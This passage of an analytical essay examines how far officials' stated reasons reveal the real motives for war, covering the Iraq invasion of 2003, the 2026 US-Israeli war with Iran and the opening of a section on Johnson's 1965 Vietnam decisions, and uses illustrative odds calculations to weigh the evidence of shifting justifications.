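| Mazarr | An irrevocable commitment by December 2001, short of a formal decision |
| Prados | Early spring 2002 |
| Haass | July 2002 |
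| Leffler | January 2003 |

Mazarr's account fits the documents best. By the end of 2001 Bush seems to have committed himself to getting rid of Saddam, but he had not decided how or when. Butt's date is hard to reconcile with Bush's choice to leave Iraq until later, and accepting Leffler's means discounting what Bush said in the spring of 2002 and what Rice told Haass that July. Whichever date is right, Rumsfeld's memo shows that at least one important official was worried about Iraqi weapons before the decision. The order of events therefore doesn't show that the weapons were an afterthought, and it leaves open how much they mattered.

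### The reason everyone could agree on

Seven weeks after the invasion, with no weapons found, Wolfowitz appeared to reveal how the administration had chosen its public case for war. *Vanity Fair* quoted him as saying, "For bureaucratic reasons we settled on one issue, weapons of mass destruction". He added that it was the one reason everyone could agree on. CNN (2003) showed the quotation on screen and interviewed the reporter, Sam Tanenhaus, about why people were talking about it.

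The Pentagon then published its own transcript. SourceWatch's *Claim that weapons of mass destruction were in Iraq* sets the two versions side by side and notes that Tanenhaus had not taped the telephone call. In the Pentagon's version, Wolfowitz said that, for "reasons that have a lot to do with the U.S ...", officials settled on weapons as the "core reason". The magazine's wording was similar, but its omission was more serious. Wolfowitz went on to say that there had always been three concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism and Saddam's treatment of his own people.

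On 28 May, Wolfowitz explained what he meant by bureaucracy in the US Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary Wolfowitz Interview with Karen DeYoung, Washington Post* (2003). He said the intelligence agencies had argued a good deal about how deeply Iraq was involved in terrorism, but he could hardly remember them agreeing on anything as fully as they did on its chemical and biological weapons. He said the connection between terrorism and such weapons had worried Bush most from the beginning. Three days later, in the US Department of Defense's *Wolfowitz Interview with Maria Ressa, CNN International* (2003), he called the magazine's quotation a misquote.

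In a paragraph reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *What Wolfowitz Really Said*, Tanenhaus wrote that Wolfowitz "admitted" the weapons had never been the most important reason for war. The quoted sentence doesn't support that. Some newspapers went further and reported that the real reason was to let American troops leave Saudi Arabia, where their presence made them a target. But in the transcript passage reproduced in the Washington Monthly, Wolfowitz was listing things that had changed since the war. He called the withdrawal from Saudi Arabia "huge" and said it had gone almost unnoticed, so it was a benefit he welcomed and perhaps one he had hoped for.

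Nobody could find the weapons in May 2003, so Wolfowitz had a motive to play them down by saying that there had always been three reasons for the war. But Largio's count supports him on this point, because weapons, terrorism and Saddam's cruelty were all prominent in what officials said in the autumn of 2001. Wolfowitz's remark is good evidence that the administration chose which reason to emphasise, but not that it had made the reason up.

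His claim about agreement also needs qualifying, because the agencies largely agreed about chemical and biological weapons but were divided over the nuclear programme, the most frightening part of the public case. In 2001 the CIA endorsed an analyst's view that Iraq wanted 60,000 aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Within a day of one CIA report, government nuclear scientists replied that the tubes were the wrong size, and the Energy Department pointed out that they closely resembled tubes Iraq had used for rockets. According to the National Security Archive, State Department officials were planning how to publicise the seizure of a shipment "to our advantage" before anyone had finished examining the tubes.

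The CIA still produced at least nine reports in the summer of 2002 saying the tubes proved Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. On 8 September the New York Times reported the claim from documents the White House had leaked, and Rice said on television the same day that the tubes were suitable only for nuclear weapons. She warned against waiting for a "smoking gun" that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. Bush had received the CIA's reports, so he may have believed the claim. But Rice presented it as certain when the government's own specialists disputed it.

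Wolfowitz's remark illustrates a difficulty with asking for "the" reason for a collective decision. Suppose the minister of transport now needs two colleagues to approve closing the railway line. The finance minister wants the savings, and the environment minister wants to turn the track into a nature reserve. All three think the embankment is weak, but only the transport minister would close the line because of it. When they draft a joint announcement, they will probably talk about the embankment. Two of the three would then be giving a reason that didn't persuade them to close the line, without anyone having to lie or change their mind.

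Concern about the embankment may also be essential to the result. If an engineer proves the embankment sound, the transport minister will withdraw her support, and the other two may not be able to persuade the cabinet without her. A reason can determine what a group does even if it is the main motive of only one member.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2002. Stieb describes Rumsfeld and Cheney, by then vice-president, as mainly interested in reasserting American power, while Wolfowitz also hoped to spread liberal government. Bush held some of both views. Powell, the secretary of state, supported the war without much enthusiasm and wanted to go through the UN first. All of them could cite weapons as a reason in public, and Democrats in Congress found that reason hard to oppose.

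Blair also had a legal reason to focus on Iraq's weapons. At the July meeting his attorney-general told him that wanting regime change was not a legal basis for war, and that neither self-defence nor humanitarian intervention could justify it in this case. That left authorisation by the UN Security Council, which had passed resolutions about Iraq's weapons for a decade. To join an American invasion lawfully, Blair had to argue mainly about disarmament, whatever else he thought of Saddam.

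In a survey that Butt cites, Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall asked foreign policy experts ten years after the invasion which of thirteen motives had moved each of the main figures. Asserting American dominance came first for all of them, but 53 per cent of the experts chose it for Bush and 70 per cent for Cheney. The experts were judging other people's minds from a distance, so their answers prove little about motives. But the answers suggest that one should apply the tests to each person before drawing conclusions about the administration as a whole.

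### Fear or pretext

Historians have divided into two camps over what drove the decision. Stieb calls them the security school, which holds that Bush went to war to protect the country, and the hegemony school, which holds that he wanted to preserve or extend American dominance. The first includes Leffler and Robert Jervis. Butt belongs to the second, and the political scientist James Lebovic has made many of the same criticisms of Leffler.

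Leffler built much of his book *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) on interviews with the officials who planned the war. He believes them when they say they were afraid. After September 2001 they expected another attack, blamed themselves for missing the first one, and thought they could no longer tolerate a hostile ruler with terrible weapons and a history of helping terrorists. In this account Iraq had changed very little, but Bush would now accept much less risk. Bush wrote in his memoirs that Saddam had once been a problem that America "might have been able to manage".

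The private record supports part of this. Leffler cites seven documents written at the time in which officials described their motive as self-defence. Rumsfeld had worried privately about an Iraqi bomb before the attacks. Planning slides from August 2002, in a National Security Archive chronology, list the military's assumptions, including that the Iraqi regime "has WMD capability". The invading troops carried protective equipment. Officials who knew that the weapons did not exist would have had little reason to plan around them in secret, and Jervis reasonably concludes that Bush and his colleagues believed they were real.

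But the security school also has to prove that this sincere belief motivated the decision. The finance minister in the railway cabinet also believes that the embankment is weak. Butt makes this point against the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argued that the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. He says that they relied on four quotations, from Bush's State of the Union address, Powell's presentation to the UN, a White House spokesman and Rice's memoirs. All four come from people who were selling or defending the war. They prove that weapons were central to the administration's argument for war, but Debs and Monteiro needed evidence about its decision.

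Butt argues instead that Bush fought a "performative war". The September attacks had humiliated the United States, and its leaders wanted to show the world that defying it was dangerous. Afghanistan was too weak an opponent to show this, whereas Saddam was well known and had already survived one American war. On this theory, no concession would have saved him, because fighting was how the United States meant to send its message.

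Much private evidence supports this view. On the evening of the attacks, Rumsfeld said the United States needed to bomb something besides Afghanistan to "prove that we're, you know, big and strong". Two days later he suggested that the damage America could do in Iraq might make other governments reconsider their support for terrorists. On 30 September he advised Bush to aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and one or two other states. Aaron Friedberg, who advised Cheney, recalled that the vice-president wanted to show that America was able and willing to strike at someone.

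Much of this evidence also fits the security school. Rumsfeld told Bush that an important aim of the war was to make states stop supporting terrorism, and Friedberg said the purpose of the demonstration was "to reestablish deterrence". People who think this way are afraid of being attacked again. Butt's evidence does cast doubt on whether they were afraid of Iraq's weapons in particular. If the aim was to frighten Syria, Libya and Iran, Saddam could serve as an example whether or not he had any nerve gas. The stated reason could then be secondary even though fear did motivate the war.

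If weapons were the main motive, the choice of Iraq is hard to explain. North Korea had a more advanced nuclear programme, Iran supported terrorists more actively, and American intelligence agencies did not place Iraq among their five most pressing concerns in early 2002. The desire for American dominance, which the hegemony school emphasises, does not easily explain the timing, because it was much older than 2001 and had not produced an invasion. Stieb suggests that hegemony may help to explain why Bush chose Iraq, while fear explains why he acted when he did. He adds that almost nobody can imagine the invasion without the September 11 attacks.

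The three years after UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 provide a rough test of removal. American leaders suspected during that time that Saddam was rebuilding his weapons, but they did not invade. The suspicion was therefore not enough by itself, just as Saddam's brutality had not been enough for the elder Bush before August 1990. The suspicion may still have been one of several things that George W. Bush needed before he would go to war.

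The private record gives much less support to the alleged link with al-Qaeda than to the claims about weapons. On 12 September 2001 Bush told his counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, to find out whether Saddam had been involved in the previous day's attacks, and persisted after Clarke answered that al-Qaeda had done it. Clarke's office found only weak anecdotal evidence. On 21 September the CIA told Bush and his senior advisers that it had no evidence of an Iraqi role in the attacks or of significant cooperation with al-Qaeda. Four months later a Pentagon official who had been looking for connections wrote to Feith, "So far we have discovered few direct links."

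Bush's questions to Clarke suggest that he suspected Saddam and badly wanted to be right. By 2002, however, officials had seen several reports that the evidence of a connection with al-Qaeda was thin, yet they kept hinting at one, and many voters came to believe in it. The best defence is that they were worried about what Saddam might do in future, and Leffler stresses their fear that he might give weapons to "any terrorists". A leader can hold that fear without thinking Saddam had already helped al-Qaeda, but it doesn't excuse the hints about a past connection.

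Leffler's critics mostly object to his trust in his witnesses. Richard Immerman, who reviewed Leffler's book in *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), had written about Wolfowitz without interviewing him because he didn't see how he could believe what Wolfowitz said. Leffler answered that he had checked the interviews against documents, and that the men he portrayed as too fearful and too proud would not enjoy his book.

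Frank Costigliola, who introduced the discussion, argued that people tend to remember the past in ways that protect their conscience, so the officials may have been "spinning" the story for themselves as well as for Leffler. What they remember as fear may also have included ambition and excitement. Ernest Jones would have recognised such accounts as evasions. Even an honest witness can misremember in this way, so the documents from 2001 and 2002 deserve more weight than anything the officials said twenty years later.

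Leffler also distinguishes motives from goals. He accepts that Bush wanted a more democratic Iraq but denies that this moved him to invade. The distinction is sensible, since a person can welcome a result that wasn't their reason for acting. But it also makes his argument hard to refute, because he can reclassify any evidence of ambition as evidence of a goal. To find out whether fear of the weapons led Bush to invade, we would need to know what he would have done if that fear had gone away.

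### What the inspections could have settled

In the autumn of 2002 Bush took the advice of Powell and Blair and went to the United Nations. He demanded that Saddam readmit weapons inspectors or be removed from power, while the United States sent troops to the region. Rice called this "coercive diplomacy". If Bush would have accepted a disarmed Iraq under Saddam, the weapons were probably his main motive, but if he would have invaded anyway, some other motive was enough for him to go to war. The inspections came closest to testing this, because they might have dealt with the weapons without an invasion.

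Inspectors returned in November. Over the next four months they made more than 700 visits to more than 500 sites and found no weapons stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. From January, Iraq gave them the access they asked for, including to presidential compounds. Iraqi intermediaries offered to let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search the country. Bush refused the inspectors' request for more time and invaded in March.

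Butt calls this the problem of "taking yes for an answer". He argues that a government that feared Iraqi weapons should have become less eager for war as the inspectors' reports came in. British intelligence had estimated in 2002 that Iraq would need at least five years to produce a nuclear device if it escaped sanctions, so there was time to continue the inspections. American and British agencies gave the inspectors little help. Tenet told them of about three dozen suspected sites, but none contained anything.

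The argument is strong, but it assumes that officials trusted the search. Suppose an official is 95 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks that inspectors have a one in five chance of finding them if they exist. After a fruitless search he should still be about 94 per cent sure. If he thinks the inspectors have a nine in ten chance, he should then be only about 66 per cent sure. An official with a low opinion of inspectors could therefore ignore their reports without being insincere.

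Many officials had a low opinion of the inspectors. Wolfowitz reminded the Washington Post that after the 1991 war the International Atomic Energy Agency had been ready to declare that Iraq had no nuclear programme, but discovered months later that Iraq had been pursuing about four routes to a bomb. He thought Iraq had since had twelve years to practise hiding things. But the inspectors had also learned from 1991, and by 2003 they had far more information about Iraq than they had started with in 1991.

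This defence of Bush's sincerity weakens the claim that he was offering peace. If no search could have reassured him, the inspectors could not have prevented the war by searching. Leffler and others who think the offer was genuine reply that Bush was testing Saddam's willingness to cooperate. On their account, Bush and Blair agreed in the summer of 2002 that war would be unnecessary if Saddam disclosed his weapons and gave them up.

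Saddam could have passed the test by handing over his stockpiles, but he had none. He could only open his buildings, produce his records and deny having any, and his denials sounded like the lies Bush expected. Bush may have sincerely believed that he was offering Saddam a way to avoid war when none existed. The failure of the inspections to stop the war is therefore weaker evidence of pretext than Butt suggests, although it is also poor evidence that Bush wanted them to succeed.

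Officials' remarks about a peaceful outcome are more revealing. In August 2002 Powell warned Bush that the UN "might be able to solve it", which would mean no war and a less clean result than removing Saddam. He evidently thought Bush might not welcome this. Feith told a senior commander that the strategy for Iraq could not accept surrender. Blair wrote to Bush in July that he worried Saddam might draw them into negotiation. However, Bush did go to the UN, against the wishes of Cheney and Rumsfeld, who feared it would get in the way. If he had wanted only a formality before the invasion, he was taking a real risk that Saddam would comply well enough to undermine the case for war.

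The Downing Street minutes show how an ultimatum on weapons inspectors might either disarm Iraq or justify invading it. Straw proposed the ultimatum and said it would help with the legal justification for using force. At the same meeting John Scarlett, who chaired Britain's intelligence committee, predicted that Saddam would readmit inspectors only if he thought the threat of attack was real. The people drafting the ultimatum did not have to agree on which outcome they hoped for.

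Based on his own research, Stieb doubts that Bush was trying to restore the policy of containing Iraq. Bush had already argued in 2002 that containment could not deal with a state that might arm terrorists, and his administration set such a high standard for the inspections that they were almost bound to fail. As a compromise between the two camps, Stieb proposes that officials were so pessimistic about Saddam's compliance that they had in effect decided on war without making the decision final. That seems the most likely account of Bush, but Cheney and Rumsfeld probably wanted the invasion however the inspections turned out.

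Lebovic may have found the best evidence that weapons were a secondary concern. Costigliola and colleagues report that he asks why officials who were so worried about Iraq's weapons made it such a low priority to find and secure them during the invasion. Terrorists could have looted an unguarded store, which was the disaster the war was supposed to prevent. The administration had also never asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' formal joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons, although people who fear a weapons programme usually want to know how large it is and where the weapons are. The agencies wrote one in a hurry in September 2002 because members of Congress demanded it.

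Carelessness may explain why the weapons sites were neglected. Bush and his advisers planned badly for nearly everything that would follow Saddam's fall, though they all wanted a stable Iraq, and Leffler describes a badly managed administration. Neglecting the weapons sites doesn't prove that they didn't care about weapons, any more than neglecting the occupation proves that they didn't care who governed Iraq. But carelessness is a weaker explanation for Bush's failure to ask the intelligence agencies for an estimate, because asking would have taken almost no effort and he had more than a year to do it.

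A public inquiry into Britain's part in the war, chaired by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, reported in 2016. It concluded that Blair's government joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options and that "military action at that time was not a last resort". It also criticised ministers for presenting the threat from Iraq's weapons with more certainty than the intelligence justified. Butt thinks the first finding applies equally to the United States. That finding counts heavily against the later claim by Rice and others that Bush had run out of alternatives. Neither finding proves that Bush or Blair disbelieved in the weapons, since people often overstate a danger they think is real.

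The inquiry also published Blair's letters to Bush, which historians have interpreted differently. On 11 October 2001 Blair wrote that he had no doubt "we need to deal with Saddam", but that attacking Iraq at once would lose them the Arab world, Russia and probably half of the European Union. He was sure they could devise a strategy for "a later date". Butt thinks the letter shows that the two men had already agreed on war and were discussing how to sell it. Leffler thinks they were setting a rough timetable for pressing Iraq to disarm. Blair's report of a willingness in the Middle East to "get Saddam out" supports Butt's reading of the aim, but Blair had not yet said how they would do it, which leaves room for Leffler's reading of the means.

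## The Iran war of 2026: what shifting reasons prove while the records are closed

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and the opening attack killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump and his officials gave so many reasons for the war that within a week reporters were publishing lists of them. The papers on this war are still secret, unlike Rumsfeld's memos and Blair's letters on Iraq, so the evidence is what officials said in public and what some have told reporters anonymously.

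### Reasons in the first week

Trump announced the war in an eight-minute video, which Fortune's *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) gives in full. He said he was eliminating "imminent threats from the Iranian regime". He said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach America. He promised to destroy the missiles and the navy, stop the armed groups Iran backs abroad, and keep Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon. Then he told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing stopped.

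Other explanations followed quickly. The table draws on that address and on two dated collections of quotations, *Former Trump official on White House’s ‘challenge’ with standard practice* (Kellman and Amiri, 2026) and *What the Trump administration says about why it went to war* (Michigan Public, 2026). It also draws on reporting in *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) and *Iran operation could last weeks, Trump tells ABC News* (Karl, 2026).

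| Date | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Marco Rubio, secretary of state, in private to congressional leaders | Israel would attack, and Iran would hit American bases whoever struck first |
| 25 February | Rubio | Short-range missiles threatened American bases and partners |
| 28 February | Trump | Imminent threats, nuclear weapons, missiles, the navy, armed groups abroad |
| 1 March | Trump | "I got him before he got me", about Khamenei |
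| 2 March | Trump | Missiles that would "soon" reach America; Iran kept backing out of a deal |
| 2 March | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Missiles and drones were a shield for Iran's nuclear ambitions |
| 2 March | Rubio | The expected Israeli attack |
| 3 March | Trump | Without the war there would have been a nuclear war |
| 4 March | Karoline Leavitt, press secretary | Trump felt that Iran was going to strike American forces |

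Many of these reasons are compatible. A government might want to destroy missiles both because they threaten its bases and because they protect a nuclear programme. But officials contradicted one another about the imminent threat, Israel's role and whether they wanted to overthrow the regime.

Trump, Rubio and Leavitt used "imminent" for different dangers. Trump talked about missiles reaching America, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had reported in 2025 that Iran could have such a missile by 2035 if it decided to build one. Rubio said the threat was that Iran "would immediately come after us" if somebody attacked it, according to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026). Leavitt said Trump had "a good feeling" that Iran was going to strike American forces in the region.

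Kellman and Amiri reported, however, that on 1 March administration officials had privately told congressional staff that American intelligence did not suggest Iran was preparing to strike first. Rubio's version fits that briefing, because retaliation is not a first strike. Leavitt's fits only if Trump trusted his feeling over his intelligence agencies. This mismatch between the private briefing and the public statements is more revealing than the number of reasons given.

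Rubio's remark about Israel caused the most trouble. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) reported that no Trump official had previously been so open about Israel's part in bringing on the war. Many of Trump's supporters were furious. The next day, a reporter asked Trump whether Israel had forced his hand, and he said no: "If anything, I might have forced Israel's hand."

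Rubio had not improvised, since he had made the same argument to congressional leaders four days before the war. Mazzetti and colleagues also report that when the commentator Tucker Carlson came to the White House to argue against an attack, Trump implied that he had no choice but to join a strike Israel would launch. If that is accurate, Trump's denial is less trustworthy than Rubio's remark, and the anger on the right gave Trump an obvious motive for the denial.

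Rubio's argument may explain why the United States joined the expected Israeli attack at the start, but it doesn't explain why Trump let that attack go ahead. In December Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked Trump to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites, and in January he asked Trump to postpone an American strike until Israel's defences were ready. Since Netanyahu had sought his approval, Trump could presumably have refused it.

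Officials reversed their position on regime change within days. Trump had told Iranians that the government would be "yours to take". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House offers shifting rationales for war with Iran* reported that by 2 March he was leaving this out, and Hegseth said the conflict was "not a so-called regime change war". On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender and the selection of an "acceptable" leader.

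Trump's remark "I got him before he got me" referred to alleged Iranian plots to kill him. ABC News reported that the Justice Department had charged an Iranian man over one of them in November 2024, and that Iran denied it. On 4 March Hegseth announced that American forces had killed the head of the unit responsible, but he stressed that the man had not been the initial focus of the war, according to GDN Online. Karl, who took Trump's call, thought the plot was clearly on Trump's mind when he ordered the attack. The remark is better evidence that Trump was pleased afterwards than that revenge was his motive. Still, revenge could have influenced him without appearing among his official reasons, and counting those reasons would not reveal it.

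Trump's earliest threat was over a different issue. On 2 January he promised to rescue Iranian protesters if the regime killed them. By late January the regime had crushed the protests, yet American planning for war continued, much as the doctors in Jones's example kept prescribing valerian after giving up the theory behind it. But Netanyahu had raised the missile sites with Trump before the January threat, so the protests were probably never the only reason for the planning.

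### The programme Trump had already "obliterated"

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump announced that they were "COMPLETELY DESTROYED", and Rubio dismissed reports that the damage had set Iran back only a few months. Eight months later both men defended a war with Iran partly on nuclear grounds.

The two positions are compatible if Iran had started to rebuild what the bombs destroyed, as Trump said in his address. But the evidence was thin. Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June. Satellite photographs showed new activity at two of them, which suggested that Iran was assessing the damage or perhaps recovering material. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, a research group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was no sign of Iran rebuilding anything.

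American intelligence agencies had also estimated that before the June strikes Iran would probably have needed less than a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that afterwards it would need four to eight months. Trump's aides nevertheless justified the war by warning that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb, according to ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026). On 4 March Trump said that the programme had been obliterated and that Iran would have had a weapon in two weeks if the United States had not struck. If he meant the strikes of June 2025, his two claims are consistent, but the second does not justify attacking again in 2026.

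The choice of targets also casts more doubt on the urgency of the nuclear danger than on whether officials cared about it. After more than three days and a thousand airstrikes, the United States and Israel had left Iran's main nuclear installations largely alone. Hegseth's argument that missiles shielded the nuclear programme offers an explanation, since someone who believed that might well destroy the missiles first. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of enriched uranium, believed to be buried under the bombed sites, and a president could reasonably worry about that without thinking a bomb was two weeks away.

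### Clear objectives and unclear reasons

Leavitt rejected the whole complaint. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Karoline Leavitt blasts ‘left-wing media’ over ‘mixed messaging’ claims about Epic Fury*, she accused journalists of "pushing a fake narrative" about Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign. The fullest version of her defence is The White House's *President Trump’s Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (2026), which appeared on 1 April. It collects more than thirty statements by officials to show that four objectives had been "clear and unwavering" from the first day:

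- destroying Iran's ballistic missiles and the factories that make them
- destroying its navy
- ending its support for armed groups abroad
- making sure it never acquires a nuclear weapon

Trump did name all four in his address, so the defence is partly right. But the statements in the collection vary more than its title suggests. On 30 March Rubio listed Iran's air force, navy, missile launchers and weapons factories, told people to write them down, and said that Trump had laid them out on the first night, although Trump had not mentioned the air force. Rubio and Leavitt both left out the armed groups that day, though Leavitt had included them on 10 March. These changes are small, and the missiles and the navy remained among the main aims throughout. The larger omission is Trump's call for Iranians to take over their government, which the White House did not count as an objective.

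Objectives such as "Destroy the navy" also describe what the military should do, but they don't explain why the country had to go to war in February 2026, which is what critics were asking. Leavitt could be right that the military aims were fairly stable, and her critics could also be right that officials disagreed about why the war could not wait.

Some people on Trump's own side complained about the explanations. The conservative commentator Matt Walsh called the messaging "to put it mildly, confused", according to The Daily Signal. David Schenker, an official in Trump's first administration, told Kellman and Amiri that governments normally agree on a rationale before a war and then stick to it, which was "a challenge for this administration". Someone can accept these criticisms and still support the war. Most Republicans in Congress supported it, citing Iran's record of terrorism and its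 nuclear ambitions.

The best argument that there were good reasons for the strikes came from a former American intelligence official who spoke anonymously before they began. Protests and economic trouble had weakened the Iranian regime, he said, but it was rebuilding its missile force faster than American agencies had expected. In a year, it might have recovered, built more missiles and spread them more widely. He called the moment "the sweet spot". Nobody would have needed to invent this argument after the decision, and it explains the timing better than the public talk of imminent threats.

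The argument is also awkward to make in public, because it amounts to defending an attack on an enemy while he is weak. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, pointed out that having weapons "is not the same thing as presenting an imminent threat of an armed attack". Trump's officials may have talked about imminence for legal reasons, much as Blair had to argue about disarmament, though no reporting so far shows that they did. Even so, an official who has a real reason for war and exaggerates its urgency is misleading people, not just presenting the case badly.

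### An aim the war created

By the summer, one of the main American aims was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. This cannot have been a reason for the February attack, because the strait was open when Trump started the war and Iran closed most of it in response. But it is a good explanation for some later decisions, just as the minister of transport may learn something on Wednesday that stops her from reversing Monday's choice.

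Its growing importance shows in the statements collected by Sherman (2026), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. On 19 March Trump said Iran was nearly demolished and "the only thing is the strait". Two days later he threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it opened the strait fully. On 7 April he suspended the attacks after saying that Iran had agreed to open the strait fully. When talks failed on 12 April, he said that only the nuclear point really mattered, and announced a naval blockade. By 29 May his terms for a deal included a ban on nuclear weapons, the destruction of Iran's enriched material and an open strait without tolls.

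A memorandum signed in June failed. In July Trump met his advisers to discuss a much larger offensive, and Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026) reported that he seemed willing to do enough damage to make Iran open the strait and accept his nuclear demands. By late August his administration had turned to economic pressure instead.

On 9 November, days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, Trump told reporters that the war "militarily is effectively over" (Madhani, 2026, *War with Iran ‘effectively over’*), but he still wanted a lasting solution to the nuclear programme. On 4 December, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran would not drop any of its seven conditions for reopening the strait. Trump was arguing that the blockade made both a deal and further American strikes unnecessary, although he thought it would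 "make sense" for Israel to attack again.

Trump's willingness to settle for this is weak evidence that he did not fear an Iranian bomb. Experts have said that seizing the buried uranium without Iran's consent would take a large and dangerous deployment of troops, and American stocks of key weapons were running down. His willingness to stop shows how much he would sacrifice for the nuclear aim after months of war, which may be much less than he expected to sacrifice in February.

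### How much shifting reasons prove

A short calculation can show why a long list of changing reasons is weaker evidence than it feels. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose there are two possible explanations of the first week. In one, officials found their justification after the decision. In the other, they had several real reasons and several people explaining them. The rule for weighing a piece of evidence is:

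new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the justification came second ÷ chance of the evidence if there were several real reasons)

Suppose shifting reasons appear in 80 per cent of cases where the justification came after the decision, and in 60 per cent of cases where several spokesmen had several real reasons. Seeing shifting reasons then multiplies the odds that the justification came after the decision by 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33. Someone who started at 50 per cent should move to about 57 per cent.

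Suppose a document turns up in which an official privately asks colleagues to find a justification for a war already decided on. Such documents are rare even when the justification came after the decision, because people seldom write these requests down. But they are much rarer when the justification came first, so finding one would be strong evidence that the justification was found afterwards.

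| Evidence | Chance if the justification came second | Chance if there were several real reasons | Odds multiplied by | An undecided reader moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting reasons | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| A private request for a justification | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| No such request in a complete record | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 42% |

The 60 per cent figure is the most open to challenge. If Schenker is right that governments normally settle on a rationale first, shifting reasons might appear in only 20 per cent of sincere cases. The odds would then rise fourfold, taking the undecided reader to 80 per cent. But Schenker also thought that this administration in particular had trouble keeping to a message. If its officials contradict one another whatever they are defending, their contradictions are weak evidence about this decision.

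It is also a mistake to count each contradiction as separate evidence, because they are not independent. Once it is clear that Trump, Rubio and Hegseth are explaining the war without an agreed account, another version is hardly surprising on either explanation. Multiplying the odds by 1.33 for each of ten contradictions would raise them about 18-fold and seem to prove the case when it does not. The same caution applies to Largio's 27 reasons for invading Iraq.

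Nobody has reported that officials in the Iran case privately asked for a justification, as records show officials did in the dispute over the US census. While the files are closed, the lack of such a report is very weak evidence against post hoc rationalisation. If a request had only a one in ten chance of leaking by now, the lack of a report would multiply the odds of rationalisation by 0.97, lowering an undecided reader's estimate from 50 per cent to just over 49.

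### What anonymous officials remember

Reporters have reconstructed some of the private meetings. The most detailed account comes from a forthcoming book and appears in The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. On 11 February Netanyahu told Trump and his advisers in the White House that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme and bring down the regime. "Sounds good to me," Trump replied. The next day American intelligence officials told Trump's advisers that killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military were achievable, but that an uprising and a new secular government were not. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical", and Trump said regime change would be "their problem".

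At the last full meeting, on 26 February, Trump said, "I think we need to do it." His reasons were that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon and must not be able to fire missiles at Israel or around the region. Several advisers said he had effectively made up his mind weeks earlier.

That early decision does not show that Trump found his reasons later. He had long regarded Iran as uniquely dangerous, and Netanyahu had been talking to him about the missiles since December. Trump repeated both of his private reasons in his public address two days later. But in public he also spoke of missiles reaching America, which he reportedly had not mentioned in the meeting. And he invited Iranians to overthrow their government sixteen days after his intelligence chief had ridiculed the idea, although he may have hoped for an uprising without counting on one.

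Nobody in the account asks for a reason to fight. The closest anyone comes is when Steven Cheung, the communications director, asks how they would explain away eight months of insisting that the nuclear sites had been obliterated. This is weak evidence of a search for a justification, because the old claim got in the way of the new one, and a communications director would have to deal with that even if the nuclear argument were sincere.

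The negotiations tested Trump's reasons in roughly the way a cheap repair might test the minister of transport's. Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, offered Iran free nuclear fuel if it stopped enriching uranium. Iran refused and presented a seven-page plan that included future enrichment at levels that alarmed the envoys. Trump later said he had realised towards the end of the talks that "these guys weren't going to get there". The White House also postponed a planned strike to allow one more round of talks. But Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, said the talks were making progress, and the weeks of diplomacy gave the Pentagon time to assemble its forces. Trump may have wanted a deal only on terms he expected Iran to reject.

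These accounts depend on people with reputations to protect. The version that Mazzetti and colleagues published on the third day of the war mainly shows Vice-President JD Vance arguing that the United States should "go big and go fast". The April version, published after Iran had closed the strait and fuel prices had risen, describes him as the inner circle's strongest opponent of the war, who argued for overwhelming force only once an attack seemed certain. Both may be true, but the change in emphasis suited him.

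The accounts also differ on what Kushner and Witkoff told Trump after the final talks. In the March account, they said they did not think they could reach a deal. In the April account, they said they could probably negotiate something, but it would take months. If Trump heard what the April account describes, he chose war over a slower way of dealing with the nuclear programme, and a note of that call would be better evidence of his reasons than anything his spokesmen said in the first week.

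## The Vietnam decisions of 1965: evidence that private reasoning shaped the choice

Historians of the Vietnam War have the kind of evidence still missing for Iran. They can read what President Lyndon Johnson's advisers wrote to him in secret and listen to recordings of his telephone calls. In 1965 Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against communist North Vietnam. He then sent a large army to save South Vietnam, an American ally that was losing to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents supplied by the North.

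When Johnson announced the reinforcements on 28 July, he cited the failure to stand up to aggressors in the 1930s, a comparison Bush also used against Saddam in 1990. Sceptics think such comparisons explain nothing, because leaders go to war for other reasons, such as votes or prestige, and then look for a historical episode that makes the war seem wise, which they can find for almost any policy.

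The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong disagreed. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to argue that leaders also think with analogies. He believed that three of them could account for what Johnson chose:

- **Munich, 1938.** Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and he went on to start a world war.
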